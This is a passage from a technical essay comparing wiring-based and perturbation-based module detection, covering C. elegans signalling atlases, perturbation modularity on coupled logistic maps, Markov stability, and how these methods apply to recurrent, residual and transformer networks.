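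The atlas's predictions of the spontaneous correlations improved markedly when Randi and colleagues started activity in just six neurons instead of all of them. They chose those six because the resulting predictions agreed with the correlations, so part of the gain comes from the selection. But they found no subset that improved the wiring simulation in the same way, and the atlas predicted the correlations better than the simulation did even when activity started in all neurons.

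This looks like the common input in the duck-and-shadow network, with a few neurons driving much of the activity in the rest. As further evidence, *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* cites experiments in which inhibiting several highly connected neurons disrupted correlations across the brain. Randi and colleagues compared the correlations pair by pair and did not divide the neurons into modules, so their result doesn't show how far correlation would misplace a module boundary in the worm.

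### Two partitions of 188 neurons

In *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024) looked for modules in both the wiring and the measured responses. They made a graph of each, using the same 188 head neurons. An arrow runs from one neuron to another in the wiring graph if there was at least one contact, and in the response graph if the response passed the 5% threshold. The graphs leave out strength and sign.

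They then fitted a stochastic block model to each graph. This model sorts neurons into groups so that the chance of an arrow between two neurons depends, as far as possible, only on their groups and on how many arrows each neuron has. They call these groups communities. Neurons that never contact one another can share a community if they contact the same other communities, so a community need not be a module in the usual sense. Most of the communities did resemble modules, however. In both graphs, 70% of the pairs of communities had denser arrows inside each community than between the two.

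| | Wiring | Measured signalling |
|---|---|---|
| Arrows | 3,250 | 1,151 |
| Communities | 20 | 6 |
| Neurons per community | 1 to 20 | 17 to 47 |
| Odds that left and right partners share a community | 38 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Overall direction | from sensory towards motor neurons | no clear direction |

The wiring graph's extra arrows do not explain why it has more communities. When Dvali and colleagues raised the threshold for wiring until the two graphs were equally dense, the wiring graph still had 16 communities. When they lowered the threshold for signalling instead, the signalling graph still had six. The choice of method does affect the count. *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* (Emmons, 2024) used modularity analysis on the connectome of the whole worm, including its muscles, and found 10.

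Dvali and colleagues compared the partitions using the adjusted Rand score, which is 1 for identical partitions and averages 0 for random ones with the same group sizes. The score was 0.105, which is low, although a score near 1 was impossible because the partitions have different numbers of communities. Even if every wiring community fitted entirely inside a signalling community, the score would be only 0.45. Of the 1,059 pairs of neurons that share a wiring community, 391 also share a signalling community, compared with about 190 expected by chance. Dividing both graphs into the same number of groups gave lower scores, 0.002 with six groups each and 0.014 with 20.

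Much of the agreement comes from the pharynx, the muscular organ the worm feeds with. Its 20 neurons form one wiring community with no other members. Fifteen of them, plus two other neurons, form a signalling community. By chance, a community of that size would be expected to contain fewer than two of the 20. The match persists at every threshold the team tried. Without the pharyngeal neurons, the adjusted Rand score for the head falls to about 0.06.

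The likely reason is that the pharynx has only two synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous system. But it is much less isolated in the measured signalling, where its neurons send more signals than they receive and often form a dense core connected to sparser groups. The pharyngeal module has similar members in both graphs. However, a module should also interact only weakly with everything else, and the pharynx meets that condition much less well in the signalling graph.

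The most connected neurons also differ between the two graphs. In the signalling graph, 16 neurons with many arrows are also densely connected to one another, a pattern known as a rich club. The wiring has a rich club too, but the two clubs share only AVEL and AVER, a left-right pair involved in backward movement. Across all neurons, the number of arrows a neuron has in one graph correlates at only 0.22 with the number it has in the other. A researcher who used the wiring to decide which neurons to stimulate would therefore miss most of the influential ones.

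The signalling communities make some biological sense. The largest contains 20 of the 24 amphid neurons, which the worm uses to detect smells and other stimuli, and all but one of the interneurons that control movement. It may capture a route from sensation to action that the wiring partition splits up. Dvali and colleagues present this as evidence that the communities are meaningful, and it is better evidence than a high score would be, because the clustering did not use cell types. But it gives no reason to prefer one partition over the other, because the wiring communities also align with known cell types.

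Some of the signalling boundaries are probably noise. Each of the five neurons missing from that largest community has its left or right partner inside it, even though such partners usually have similar wiring and gene expression. Dvali and colleagues suggest that signalling is sensitive to left-right differences many steps away, which may partly explain these splits. But they also found that the number of arrows a neuron has correlates at 0.71 with how often the team observed it. The odds that partners share a signalling community fell to 1.3 to 1 under a stricter threshold for responses and rose to 2.4 to 1 under a looser one, as one would expect if missing arrows were separating some partners.

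### Direct and indirect effects

An arrow in the signalling graph can represent an effect that travels by any route, while the wiring graph shows only direct contacts. In a linear network whose direct connections have strengths W, the total effect of a sustained push is W + W² + W³ + …, where each term covers routes one step longer than the previous term. The sum is finite as long as these effects die away as routes get longer, but its modules can differ from those of W.

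For example, take six neurons in two clusters of three. Each neuron contacts the other two in its cluster, and one contact joins the clusters. Six of the seven links in the wiring are inside clusters, so the division into clusters has a Q of 0.36. If stimulation produces detectable responses up to two steps away, the response map has 11 links and Q for the same division falls to 0.05. If responses are detectable up to three steps away, every neuron responds to every other and Q is −0.1. The division becomes less distinct as the recording becomes more sensitive, although the wiring stays the same. In the worm, no neuron is more than four steps from any other, so more sensitive recordings could have the same effect there.

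This does not make the wiring partition the correct one. Randi and colleagues argue that total effects are the right measure for learning what stimulating some neurons does to the rest. Direct connections matter more for studying how the network develops or predicting what cutting a particular contact would do. Creamer, Leifer and Pillow's model can estimate direct connections from total effects, but it relies on knowing in advance which neurons are in contact.

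### Stimulation and the state of the worm

An artificial stimulus may also push a network beyond its normal activity. Randi and colleagues limited this risk by choosing a stimulus that produced calcium responses about as large as those to odours. But the laser activated one neuron at a time, while an odour can activate several at once, so a neuron that responds only when two others are active together would appear unconnected to both. Inhibition is also hard to detect, because a neuron must already be active for its activity to fall, and the worms showed very little spontaneous activity during the mapping. The 11% of connections that the team classed as inhibitory is therefore probably too low.

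The worms were also in an unusual state, because the researchers held them still and used a strain that moves at only about a seventh of the normal speed even when free. Responses varied between trials and between worms, sometimes even in sign, and the atlas averages over this variation. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* argues that such averages are useful for general functions but cannot explain changes in behaviour over seconds to minutes. The six signalling communities also describe an average worm, and an individual worm might have different ones when it is hungry or alarmed. Leifer, who led the atlas project, told The Transmitter that a future experiment could induce such a state and measure how the signalling changes.

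## Coupled logistic maps and the tracing of small perturbations

In the six-neuron example, the two clusters faded from the response map as the recording picked up responses further from the stimulus. Perturbation modularity, the score Kolchinsky and colleagues proposed in 2015, uses this effect. It compares where a disturbance starts with where it is after a time that the analyst can vary.

The underlying idea is that disturbances spread quickly within a module and slowly between modules. The economist Herbert Simon called systems like this nearly decomposable. Lambiotte and Schaub, in *Modularity and Dynamics on Complex Networks*, retell Simon's parable of two watchmakers, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. When the phone interrupts one watchmaker, Tempus, his unfinished watch falls apart. The other, Hora, builds from subassemblies of about ten parts, so he loses only a small part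 of his work when interrupted.

### The score

Let x be the state of a system, with one number for each variable, and let fᵗ(x) be its state t steps later. The analyst runs the system once from x and once from x + ε, where ε is a small change, usually to a single variable. The difference between the two runs at time t shows what has become of the perturbation. Its relative size in a group of variables S is

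m(S, t) = ‖[fᵗ(x + ε) − fᵗ(x)] within S‖ / ‖fᵗ(x + ε) − fᵗ(x)‖

The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of the overall size of a list of numbers. Kolchinsky and colleagues mostly use the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute values. With this norm, m(S, t) is the share of the total difference that lies in S.

Dividing by the total removes overall growth or decay, which doesn't show where the module boundaries are. Differences grow exponentially in a chaotic system and die away in a damped one. If every difference doubled at each step, the top and bottom of the fraction would both double and the share would stay the same. The drawback is that a perturbation that has faded to a billionth of its original size counts as much as one that has grown. If the two runs become identical, the fraction is zero divided by zero, and the method leaves such cases out.

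For a partition into K groups, the shares of all the groups form a list

y(t) = (m(S₁, t), …, m(S_K, t))

This description is coarse-grained, because it records how much of the perturbation is in each group but not which variables within the group carry it. The score is the autocovariance of y, meaning its covariance with itself at a later time:

Q(t) = E[y(0) · y(t)] − E[y(0)] · E[y(t)]

E is the average over all the perturbations the analyst applies, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The first term is large when perturbations are still in the groups where they began. The second term is what the first would be if a perturbation's final position did not depend on its starting position. It corrects for group size, since a group with most of the variables will contain much of any perturbation.

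For example, suppose four variables form two pairs. At each step, half of any difference in a variable stays there, 40% moves to its partner, and 5% moves to each variable in the other pair. A perturbation to one variable gives y(0) = (1, 0) and y(1) = (0.9, 0.1), so the product is 0.9. If the analyst perturbs all four variables equally often, the average of y is (0.5, 0.5) at both times, so the second term is 0.5 and the division into pairs scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Treating each variable as its own module scores 0.25. Putting all the variables in one module scores 0 in any system.

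At time 0, however, the partition that puts each variable in its own module scores highest, with 0.75 against 0.5 for the pairs, because the perturbations have not spread yet. After ten steps the pairs are still the best partition, but their score has fallen to 0.05.

According to Kolchinsky and colleagues, good partitions have scores near 1, the upper limit for the ℓ1 norm, but a partition also needs many modules to score that high. With K equal modules that leak nothing, and perturbations to one variable at a time, the score is 1 − 1/K. Scores for different numbers of modules are therefore hard to compare, since two perfectly isolated halves score 0.5 and eight perfectly isolated modules score 0.875.

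### The same score on a graph

Even a small system has far too many partitions to score one by one. With the ℓ1 norm there is a shortcut, because the share in a group is the sum of the shares in its variables. The analyst can build a graph with an edge from each variable i to each variable j, weighted by

wᵢⱼ = E[m(i, 0) m(j, t)]

If each perturbation changes one of N variables, chosen with equal probability, wᵢⱼ is 1/N times the share of i's perturbation that is in j at time t. The weights leaving i add up to the average of m(i, 0), those arriving at j add up to the average of m(j, t), and all the weights together add up to 1. The score then becomes

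Q(t) = Σ (wᵢⱼ − wᵢᵒᵘᵗ wⱼⁱⁿ)

where the sum runs over pairs in the same group. This is Newman's Q for a graph with directed edges, including an edge from each variable to itself for the part of a perturbation that stays put.

For 80 variables, the analyst needs one undisturbed run and 80 disturbed ones. The same 81 runs give the weights for every value of t, and the Louvain algorithm can then search for the best partition of each graph. Louvain is not guaranteed to find it, and *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) reports that the standard version wrongly split modules in layered networks trained to control agents.

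### Random walkers and Markov stability

Perturbation modularity generalises an older method called Markov stability. Delvenne, Yaliraki and Barahona (2008), in *Stability of graph communities across time scales*, imagine a walker moving at random along the edges of a graph. A good group traps the walker. For each group, they take the probability that the walker is there both at the start and t steps later, and subtract the probability that two independent walkers are both in the group.

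The number of steps controls how coarse the best partition is. At time 0 the best partition puts each node in its own group. At time 1 the score equals Newman's Q, and after a very long time the best partition is usually two groups or one. Delvenne and colleagues applied this to a network of 379 researchers linked by joint papers. Maximising Newman's Q gave 21 communities, but that partition was the best over only a short range of times, while a division into five lasted over a long range.

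For diffusion, the two methods give the same answer provided the analyst uses the ℓ1 norm, perturbs one variable at a time, and chooses each variable as often as a random walker would visit it in the long run. The four-variable example meets these conditions. Because diffusion is linear, the difference between a perturbed and an unperturbed run spreads exactly as a crowd of walkers would, and the share of i's perturbation in j is the probability that a walker from i has reached j.

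The remaining difference is which times each method uses. Delvenne and colleagues rank a partition by its lowest score at any time up to t, so a group that walkers leave and later re-enter gets a low rank. Perturbation modularity uses only the start and time t, so it counts a perturbation as contained even if it left the module and came back.

Other work on Markov stability affects how to read the results. *Random Walks, Markov Processes and the Multiscale Modular Organization of Complex Networks* (Lambiotte, Delvenne and Barahona, 2015) extends it to a wide range of Markov processes, each of which gives its own score. *The stability of a graph partition* (2013) states that the aim is to find relevant partitions at different scales rather than the best partition. A relevant partition should last over a fairly long range of times and survive slight changes to the graph or the search. *Markov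 dynamics as a zooming lens for multiscale community detection* (2011) reports that longer times also help with communities whose members are mostly not linked directly, such as a long chain.

### Objections to dependency networks

Kolchinsky and colleagues offer their method as an alternative to clustering a network of statistical dependences. Most of their objections to such clustering appeared in the earlier examples: the modules depend on the choice of measure and threshold and on how negative values are treated, standard null models may be unsuitable, and real influences can produce little statistical dependence. They add that it is hard to say what a high Q on a dependency network means for the behaviour of the original system.

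They also object to clustering the wiring, because the same wiring can support different dynamics. For example, a disease that can pass through a single contact will spread through a social network differently from a habit that people adopt only after several friends have.

Perturbation modularity still requires the analyst to choose a starting state, a time, a set of perturbations and a norm. It takes absolute differences, so it ignores sign, and with the ℓ1 norm it reduces to Newman's Q on a graph. Most of the choices correspond to questions about the system, such as how far a disturbance to one variable spreads in 50 steps, whereas a correlation threshold of 0.3 usually does not. The baseline also has a clear meaning, because it is the overlap one would see if the spread of a perturbation did not depend on where it began. *Prediction and Modularity in Dynamical Systems* (2011) had already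 sought a definition in the dynamics, basing modules on statistical prediction and considering state-dependent and causal versions.

### Eighty chaotic maps

Kolchinsky and colleagues tested the method on coupled logistic maps. A logistic map is a one-line rule that can produce chaos, in which tiny differences grow until two runs have nothing in common. Each variable follows

xᵢ(t+1) = (1 − γ) g(xᵢ(t)) + γ Σⱼ (kⱼᵢ/dᵢ) g(xⱼ(t)), with g(x) = 1 − αx²

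The parameter α, between 1 and 2, sets how chaotic the map is. The coupling strength γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each variable depends on the others. The number kⱼᵢ is the influence of variable j on variable i, and dᵢ is the sum of the influences on i. Unless stated otherwise, each perturbation added 0.0001 to one variable.

The first system had 80 variables with strong chaos (α = 2) and weak coupling (γ = 0.04). Its wiring had three levels of modules. Eight small modules of ten variables each had internal connections of strength 1. Pairs of small modules, joined by connections of strength 0.01, formed four medium modules. Pairs of medium modules, joined by connections of strength 0.0001, formed two large ones.

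Over 10,000 steps, the variables showed no strong correlations. Perturbation modularity recovered all three levels, one after another, as t increased. A stability check compared the best partitions at successive times using normalised mutual information, which is 1 for identical partitions. The mutual information was exactly 1 over three separate ranges of t, one for each level. After about 50 steps the perturbations had spread between the large modules, and both the mutual information and the modularity score fell to nearly 0.

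Correlation fails here, and a better null model or a lower threshold would be unlikely to help much. Each variable's next value is 96% its own mapped value, and the remaining 4% is mostly an average over the nine other variables in its module. I roughly calculate that two variables in the same small module should correlate at about 0.01, which is also the sampling error of a correlation over 10,000 steps.

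The experiment compares intervention only with correlation between values at the same moment. If an analyst predicts each variable's next value from its present value and subtracts the prediction, the remainder is mostly the average over the nine other variables in its module. The mapped value of each of those nine has a correlation of about a third with the remainder. A method that accounts for each variable's own past could therefore find the small modules without intervention, provided it can fit the curve. The weaker levels would be harder to find. The experiment shows that intervention can reveal modules that simultaneous correlation misses, but not that every observational method would miss them.

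The perturbations in this test also grow large. At α = 2, an uncoupled map roughly doubles a small difference at each step, so a change of 0.0001 grows to the size of the variable's normal range in about 14 steps. After that, the method compares two unrelated histories of the perturbed variable, and a derivative taken at the starting state would no longer describe the result. This growth helps explain why weak connections eventually matter so much, since chaos amplifies even a tiny difference once it reaches another module.

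### Modules without modular wiring

In the remaining experiments, the wiring had no modules to recover. Kolchinsky and colleagues arranged 100 maps in a ring and coupled each one equally to its nearest neighbours. They ran the ring for 10,000 steps from a random state and used the resulting state as the starting point.

With α = 1.7 and γ = 0.1, a perturbation to one variable spread to several neighbours in about 50 steps and then stopped. The ring had divided into stretches that perturbations did not leave, and the best partition kept nearly the same boundaries over a large range of time scales up to 300. With α = 1.9 and γ = 0.6, perturbations travelled around the whole ring in about 100 steps. The best partition kept changing, and its score fell to nearly 0.

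Partitioning the wiring could not have distinguished these two rings, but the result would still have looked convincing. Newman's Q is 0.8 for a ring of 100 nodes cut into ten equal arcs, wherever the cuts fall. Perturbation modularity has a similar weakness at short times, because perturbations have not yet had time to travel far from their origin. At time 0, its best score for 100 variables is 0.99 whatever the dynamics. Stable boundaries are therefore better evidence of modules than a high score.

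The team mapped where such modules occur by varying α and γ and averaging the score over ten starting states for each setting:

| Regime | Settings | Behaviour of perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | α below about 1.44 | Stay within stretches of the ring, even from a random starting state |
| Self-organised modular | For example, α between about 1.6 and 1.95 with γ near 0.1 | Stay within stretches only after the ring has run for many steps |
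| Diffuse | Most other settings | Spread round the ring, at speeds that depend on α and γ |

The last regime has no sharp boundary. At α = 1.9 and γ = 0.7, no modules remained after 100 steps, but at γ = 0.2 some were still visible at that point and had disappeared by step 200.

### State, time scale and kind of perturbation

The modules in the self-organised regime took time to form. Kolchinsky and colleagues followed the ring with α = 1.7 and γ = 0.1 for 12,000 steps from a random state. At several points, they perturbed the current state and found the best partition 300 steps later. The partition's score rose in a series of plateaus. Roughly the first 40 variables had formed modules by step 2,000, but the other 60 needed almost 7,000 steps. Although the equations and wiring stayed the same, a partition that was correct for the state at step 2,000 was wrong for a later state.

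The modules found also depend on the kind of perturbation. In the final experiment, the team changed between 1 and 25 adjacent variables at once and again looked at the effects 300 steps later. As the number grew, small modules merged into larger ones, although the dynamics and the starting state had not changed. Wide perturbations more often begin on both sides of a boundary, and those that do cannot show that the boundary blocks anything. Biologists meet the same problem when they switch off two genes together, since the cell's response can differ dramatically from its response to losing either one.

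Kolchinsky and colleagues count this sensitivity as a strength, and for many purposes it is. Brain regions may join different assemblies depending on the brain's state, and a method that always returned the same partition would miss this. But it also means that a system has no single correct set of modules, because the score is defined for a particular state, time and set of perturbations, and changing any of these can change which partition is best. In the 80-map system all three levels are correct, and the number of modules depends on the length of time considered.

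Kolchinsky and colleagues suggested, but did not try, averaging over many starting states, which would give a single partition for each time and set of perturbations. But if a boundary is in one place in half the states and elsewhere in the rest, averaging may put it where no individual state has it, or remove it.

### Limits left open

Kolchinsky and colleagues left open whether their score has a resolution limit, the tendency of Newman's Q to merge small modules in a large graph. The mapping onto Newman's Q suggests that it does at any fixed time. With K equal modules and single-variable perturbations, merging two modules raises the score once each leaks more than 1/K of its perturbations into the other. This threshold is 12.5% with eight modules and 0.1% with 1,000, so the same two modules can be separate in a small system and merge in a large one.

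Delvenne and colleagues argue that Markov stability avoids the problem because the analyst can shorten the time, even to a fraction of a step, and obtain finer partitions. This is only partly possible with coupled logistic maps, because a logistic map has no state between steps and the time cannot be shorter than one step. A single time also applies to the whole system, so a time short enough to keep small modules apart may break up a large, slow one.

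Another open question is the detectability threshold, the point below which modules exist but are too faint to find. Community detection on ordinary graphs has such a threshold. The team suggests comparing their scores with those of non-modular systems to test statistical significance, but they did not do this. They also did not check whether the modules predict the effects of interventions other than those used to find them.

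The method is also hard to apply to real data in practice, because the analyst must be able to rerun the system from a chosen state. Nobody can return a brain to exactly the same state and nudge one neuron. Kolchinsky and colleagues suggest fitting a dynamical model to recordings and perturbing the model, but the modules would then be only as good as the fit. A trained neural network avoids this problem because it can be rerun and perturbed directly.

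### Later studies

Rocha, who helped develop the method, later took a different approach to gene networks. *Dynamical Modularity in Automata Models of Biochemical Networks* (Parmer and Rocha, 2023) uses models in which each gene or protein is either on or off, and traces the changes that must follow when an experimenter sets some of them. In a model of fruit fly development, switching on the protein *engrailed* for one step set off a chain of changes lasting four steps. Holding it on produced a six-step chain that reached two more components. The same gene can also belong to one module when it is on and another when it is off, so the modules do not partition the genes.

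Trained recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another over time, are the closest match to the systems the method was built for. *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks* (Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues, 2023) compared correlated activity with the effects of small perturbations, though it did not use perturbation modularity. It computed the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that shows how each unit's next activity depends on every unit's current activity. Two units with similar rows in this matrix respond to the same influences.

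For networks trained to judge which of two noisy signals had the higher average, the similarity of Jacobian rows correlated at 0.4 with the correlations in activity, averaged over 50 networks. For a simpler task, responding to one signal and not to another, the correlation was 0.27. Both results used Jacobians from states the networks passed through while doing the task. Near fixed points, where activity would stay constant, the correlations were only 0.13 and 0.18. The agreement between correlation and perturbation therefore depends on the state and is moderate at best.

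Tanner and colleagues then tested the correlation modules by damaging the network. In the first task, cutting one module's connections to the output reduced accuracy to nearly 0% when the first signal was the right answer and had no effect when the second was. Cutting another module's connections did the reverse. Each module's activity already tracked the evidence for one answer, so this result provides less support for the modules than it appears to. In a second test, using the simpler task, they disconnected units one at a time and found that units in the same module tended to change the network's dynamics in similar ways. This supports the module boundaries, but two units can have similar effects without affecting each other, and perturbation modularity would not group them for that reason alone. When one network learned both tasks, its modules differed enough between the tasks that the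 task could be identified from the partition.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, made a comparison at a much larger scale, in three language models, treating the layers as steps in time. The units were the entries of the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. They grouped these units by correlated activity and measured how much of each layer's Jacobian they could reproduce from the average effects between groups. These averages reproduced more of the Jacobian than averages between random groups of the same sizes did.

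The same was true at all 32 layers of an untrained model with random weights, and by a wider margin than in any trained model. The architecture alone can therefore produce agreement between correlation and perturbation. Fernando and Guitchounts recommend comparing correlation-based communities with those of an untrained network, and a study applying perturbation modularity to a trained network would need the same comparison.

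Any method that sorts units into groups also assumes that each module is made up of whole units. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested this assumption in recurrent networks trained on 11 tasks. They looked for two sets of units such that deleting either one would impair one task and spare another, and scored the separation. In networks with the smooth activation function tanh, sets chosen by how much each unit's activity varied in each task scored 0.00, and an automated search for better sets reached only 0.08. Deleting combinations of activity spread across many units instead raised the score to 0.37 when the combinations had to be perpendicular and 0.47 when they did not. For these two tasks, partitioning the units would probably be of little use, even if the partition were based on perturbations.

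## Layered networks treated as dynamical systems

Perturbation modularity is high when the effects of a small perturbation stay in the group of variables where it began. Kolchinsky and colleagues designed it for systems that repeatedly apply one map to the same variables. A feedforward network applies a different map at each layer, to different units, and uses each map only once.

The score multiplies the share of a perturbation that a group holds at the start by the share it holds t steps later, so a group needs members at both times. The time t should also mean the same thing wherever a perturbation starts, and the system must run long enough for slow leaks between modules to show. A repeated map on fixed variables meets all these conditions, but many trained networks meet only some of them:

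| Architecture | Same variables at every step | Same map at every step | Steps available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain feedforward network | No | No | Number of layers |
| Residual network or transformer | Yes | No | Number of layers |
| Recurrent network | Yes | Yes | As many as the analyst wants |
| Looped model | Yes | Yes | As many as the analyst wants |
| Text generation | No, the text grows | Yes | Length of the text |

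### The four-unit network, one layer per step

An analyst can force a feedforward network into the required form by treating the activations of all its layers as one state. At each step, the first layer recomputes its values from the fixed input, and every other layer recomputes its values from the layer below. For the duck-and-shadow network, the state is (a1, b1, a2, b2).

If the analyst nudges a1, then one step later a1 has returned to the value set by the input, and a2 carries the whole nudge. For the partition into tracks, y(0) and y(1) are then both (1, 0), and after a nudge to b1 they are both (0, 1). The product is therefore always 1, the averages are (0.5, 0.5), and the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. For the partition into layers, every nudge starts in the first layer and ends in the second, so y(0) = (1, 0), y(1) = (0, 1) and the score is 0. No other partition scores above 0.25. The result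 does not depend on how often ducks and shadows appear together, because the picture never changes.

Adding a connection of weight w from the duck track to the shadow track gives b2 = b1 + w × a1. A nudge to a1 then moves a2 by 1 and b2 by w, so a share of 1/(1 + w) of the effect stays in the duck track. The score for the tracks falls to 1/(2(1 + w)), which is 1/3 when w is 0.5. With a matching connection in the other direction, the score would be (1 − w)/(2(1 + w)), or 1/6 for the same w. This second score reaches zero at w = 1, where every nudge divides equally between the tracks.

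After one more step, the second layer has recomputed its values from an undisturbed first layer, so the perturbed and unperturbed runs are identical and every share is zero divided by zero. Nudges to a2 and b2 vanish after one step, so the analyst cannot use them.

The numbers also depend on the choice to recompute the first layer's value after nudging it, and nothing in the network determines whether that convention is right. If the layer kept its nudged value instead, the runs would never merge, and the tracks would score 0.4 rather than 1/3 with the one-way connection at w = 0.5.

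### Depth in place of time

In a network of L layers, a nudge to layer k can propagate for only L − k steps. The sweep that revealed three levels of modules in the chaotic maps ran for about 50 steps. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, says that transformers have between 6 and about 100 layers, and concludes that finite-time measures must replace ideas about long-run behaviour, such as attractors.

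Scores can mislead even at the available steps. Suppose a network has two separate tracks of 32 layers, with one unit per layer in each track, and we nudge every unit that has a layer above it. One step later, the partition into tracks scores 0.5, but cutting each track into a lower and an upper half scores 0.72. Maximising Newman's Q cuts a featureless ring into arcs for the same reason. After two steps, every nudge to an odd-numbered layer has reached another odd-numbered layer, and splitting each track into odd and even layers scores 0.75. Longer times merged small modules in the chaotic maps, but here they separate neighbouring layers that work together.

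Scoring each starting layer separately and then averaging largely fixes this, because the baseline then compares units only with others in the same layer. At one step, the whole tracks score 0.5 and the halved tracks score 0.48. At two steps, the split into odd and even layers ties with the whole tracks, so choosing between them requires one-step effects.

### Residual networks and differential equations

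In a residual network, each layer adds an update to its input instead of replacing it:

x(n+1) = x(n) + f(x(n), θ(n))

Here θ(n) stands for the weights of layer n. All layers read and write the same list of units, so a group has members at every depth. The map still changes from layer to layer. If it changed slowly, the layers would resemble the small steps a computer takes to approximate a differential equation, and a single map would approximately describe any short stretch of layers.

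In *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022) worked out when this holds for networks of N layers whose updates are scaled by 1/N. The gap between the network and the equation need not shrink with depth unless neighbouring layers become more alike. In one of their examples, the weights alternate between 1 and −1, and each layer's update is the square of its weight. Every layer therefore adds 1/N, and the network outputs 1. If the equation's weight moves steadily back and forth between 1 and −1, it passes through values near zero and the equation's output is 1/3, so the gap is 2/3 at any depth.

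They also prove a positive result for networks with linear updates. If neighbouring layers start out similar and the initial loss is small, gradient descent keeps them similar, and the network approaches a differential equation as it gets deeper.

If a network closely follows a differential equation, running it backwards from its final activations approximately recovers the earlier ones. Sander and colleagues tested a training method based on this. It failed for ResNet-101, a standard image classifier, but worked for fine-tuning very deep networks that had first been trained with identical weights in every layer.

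In *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*, Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021) examined the trained weights of networks with up to 10,321 layers. With the smooth activation function tanh, the rescaled weights varied smoothly with depth. With ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs, the weights also had an irregular component, like the steps of a random walk. Removing this component raised the training loss about tenfold. Convolutional networks for classifying small photographs fitted neither pattern. None of the three kinds of network matched the usual assumption behind treating layered networks as dynamical systems, and the tanh networks fitted a different, linear equation.

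Whether a residual network behaves like an ordinary differential equation seems to depend heavily on its starting weights. According to *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* (2022), independent random weights lead to a differential equation with noise, while weights that start out varying smoothly with depth lead to an ordinary differential equation if updates are scaled by 1/L, where L is the number of layers. *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* (2023) shows that networks with these smooth starting weights still approach a differential equation after training. A researcher can therefore build a residual network for which the analogy holds, but it may not hold for one that started from independent random weights.

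Perturbation modularity can still be used when this analogy fails. The score compares only two moments, so an analyst can compute it between layer k and layer k + t regardless of what the layers between them do. But a score over ten steps from layer 2 then measures something different from a score over ten steps from layer 20, so the analyst has to report the starting layer as well as the number of steps.

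### Transformers

A transformer is a residual network with a separate residual stream for each token (a word or piece of a word). In *Flowing Through Layers*, Fein-Ashley (2025) proves that under certain smoothness conditions, a transformer's layers approach a differential equation as their number grows. The paper also proves that perturbations die away if the map is contractive. A trained model need not meet these conditions. Farid found that in Pythia, a family of open language models, training makes each layer stretch perturbations more.

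The similarity between trained layers is better evidence for the analogy. In *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) computed Jacobians for the layers of more than 30 language models, leaving out the part of the stream that passes through unchanged. After training, different layers tended to respond most strongly to the same directions of activity and to write to the same directions. Untrained models showed no such match, and models with a closer match scored better on benchmarks. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) cites studies in which a linear map almost perfectly relates adjacent layers, and others in which researchers removed many layers with little loss.

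Fernando and Guitchounts studied three language models and found that the directions a layer writes to most strongly overlapped with those the next layer reads most strongly about as little as random directions would. This can be true even if the layers are similar, though it appears to contradict that finding. If every layer reads from one direction and writes to an unrelated one, all the layers are alike, but none reads what the previous one mainly wrote. Similar layers are therefore evidence for something close to a repeated map, but not for modules that pass signals neatly from layer to layer.

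In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) trained two blocks, each applied many times in a row, to reproduce the activations of every layer of DINOv2, an image transformer. A simple classifier applied to the copy's output reached 96% of the accuracy it reached with the original. In the original, swapping layers within a stretch of similar layers preserved accuracy, but swapping layers between stretches ruined it.

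Tomar, Aasan and colleagues (2026), in *A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer*, argue that this reads too much into the similarity. Independent layers that each take a small step would look just as similar without repeating anything. They replaced each stretch with a single layer, applied once, and the shortened models remained competitive with the originals at half the depth. Small steps could also explain why the swaps did little harm. In any case, the repeated copy may not be a reliable substitute for the original network when looking for modules, because Jacobs and colleagues trained it to match activations, and two networks with the same activations on ordinary images can respond differently to a nudge.

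Other work treats the activations as a path through the layers and tests whether the path is stable. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) moved the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, to new positions at several depths. The stream returned close to its usual path after displacements in the middle layers, but often ended far away after displacements at the first layer or near the end. Fernando and Guitchounts compare the return to the behavior of an attractor. The evidence is limited because they used one short prompt and two summary dimensions, and a stream displaced near the end has hardly any layers left to recover. Recovery would not by itself lower perturbation modularity, because the score divides by the total size of the difference.

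These paths can be informative even if they don't come from applying the same map at every layer. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) uses the movement between layers to classify whether reasoning is valid, although measures of movement fixed in advance did not work for every model and dataset. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) adds that the movement alone does not determine what the model computes.

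#### Attention, normalisation and narrowing

Attention lets each token's stream draw on those of earlier tokens, so a perturbation at one position can change activity at later ones. An analyst could treat every unit at every position as a separate variable, but the number of variables would then depend on the length of the text. Summing a unit's effects over all positions avoids this but hides modules that move information between positions. Fernando and Guitchounts, who studied three models, computed their Jacobians by passing one token at a time through an isolated copy of each layer, so the Jacobians omit effects between positions.

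Normalisation is less obvious but can matter as much. Before a transformer layer uses the stream, it typically rescales a copy of it to a standard overall size, so a nudge to one unit slightly changes all the others in that copy. Suppose all the activations have the same magnitude and the layer divides them by their root-mean-square size. If the analyst adds up the absolute changes after a small nudge, half of the total comes from the other units, however many there are. With 4,096 units, each of the others changes by only 1/4,095 as much as the nudged unit. If the analyst instead takes the square root of the sum of squared changes, the others' combined change is only about 1.6% of the nudged unit's. The choice of norm matters little in the chaotic maps, but here it can decide whether a module appears to leak.

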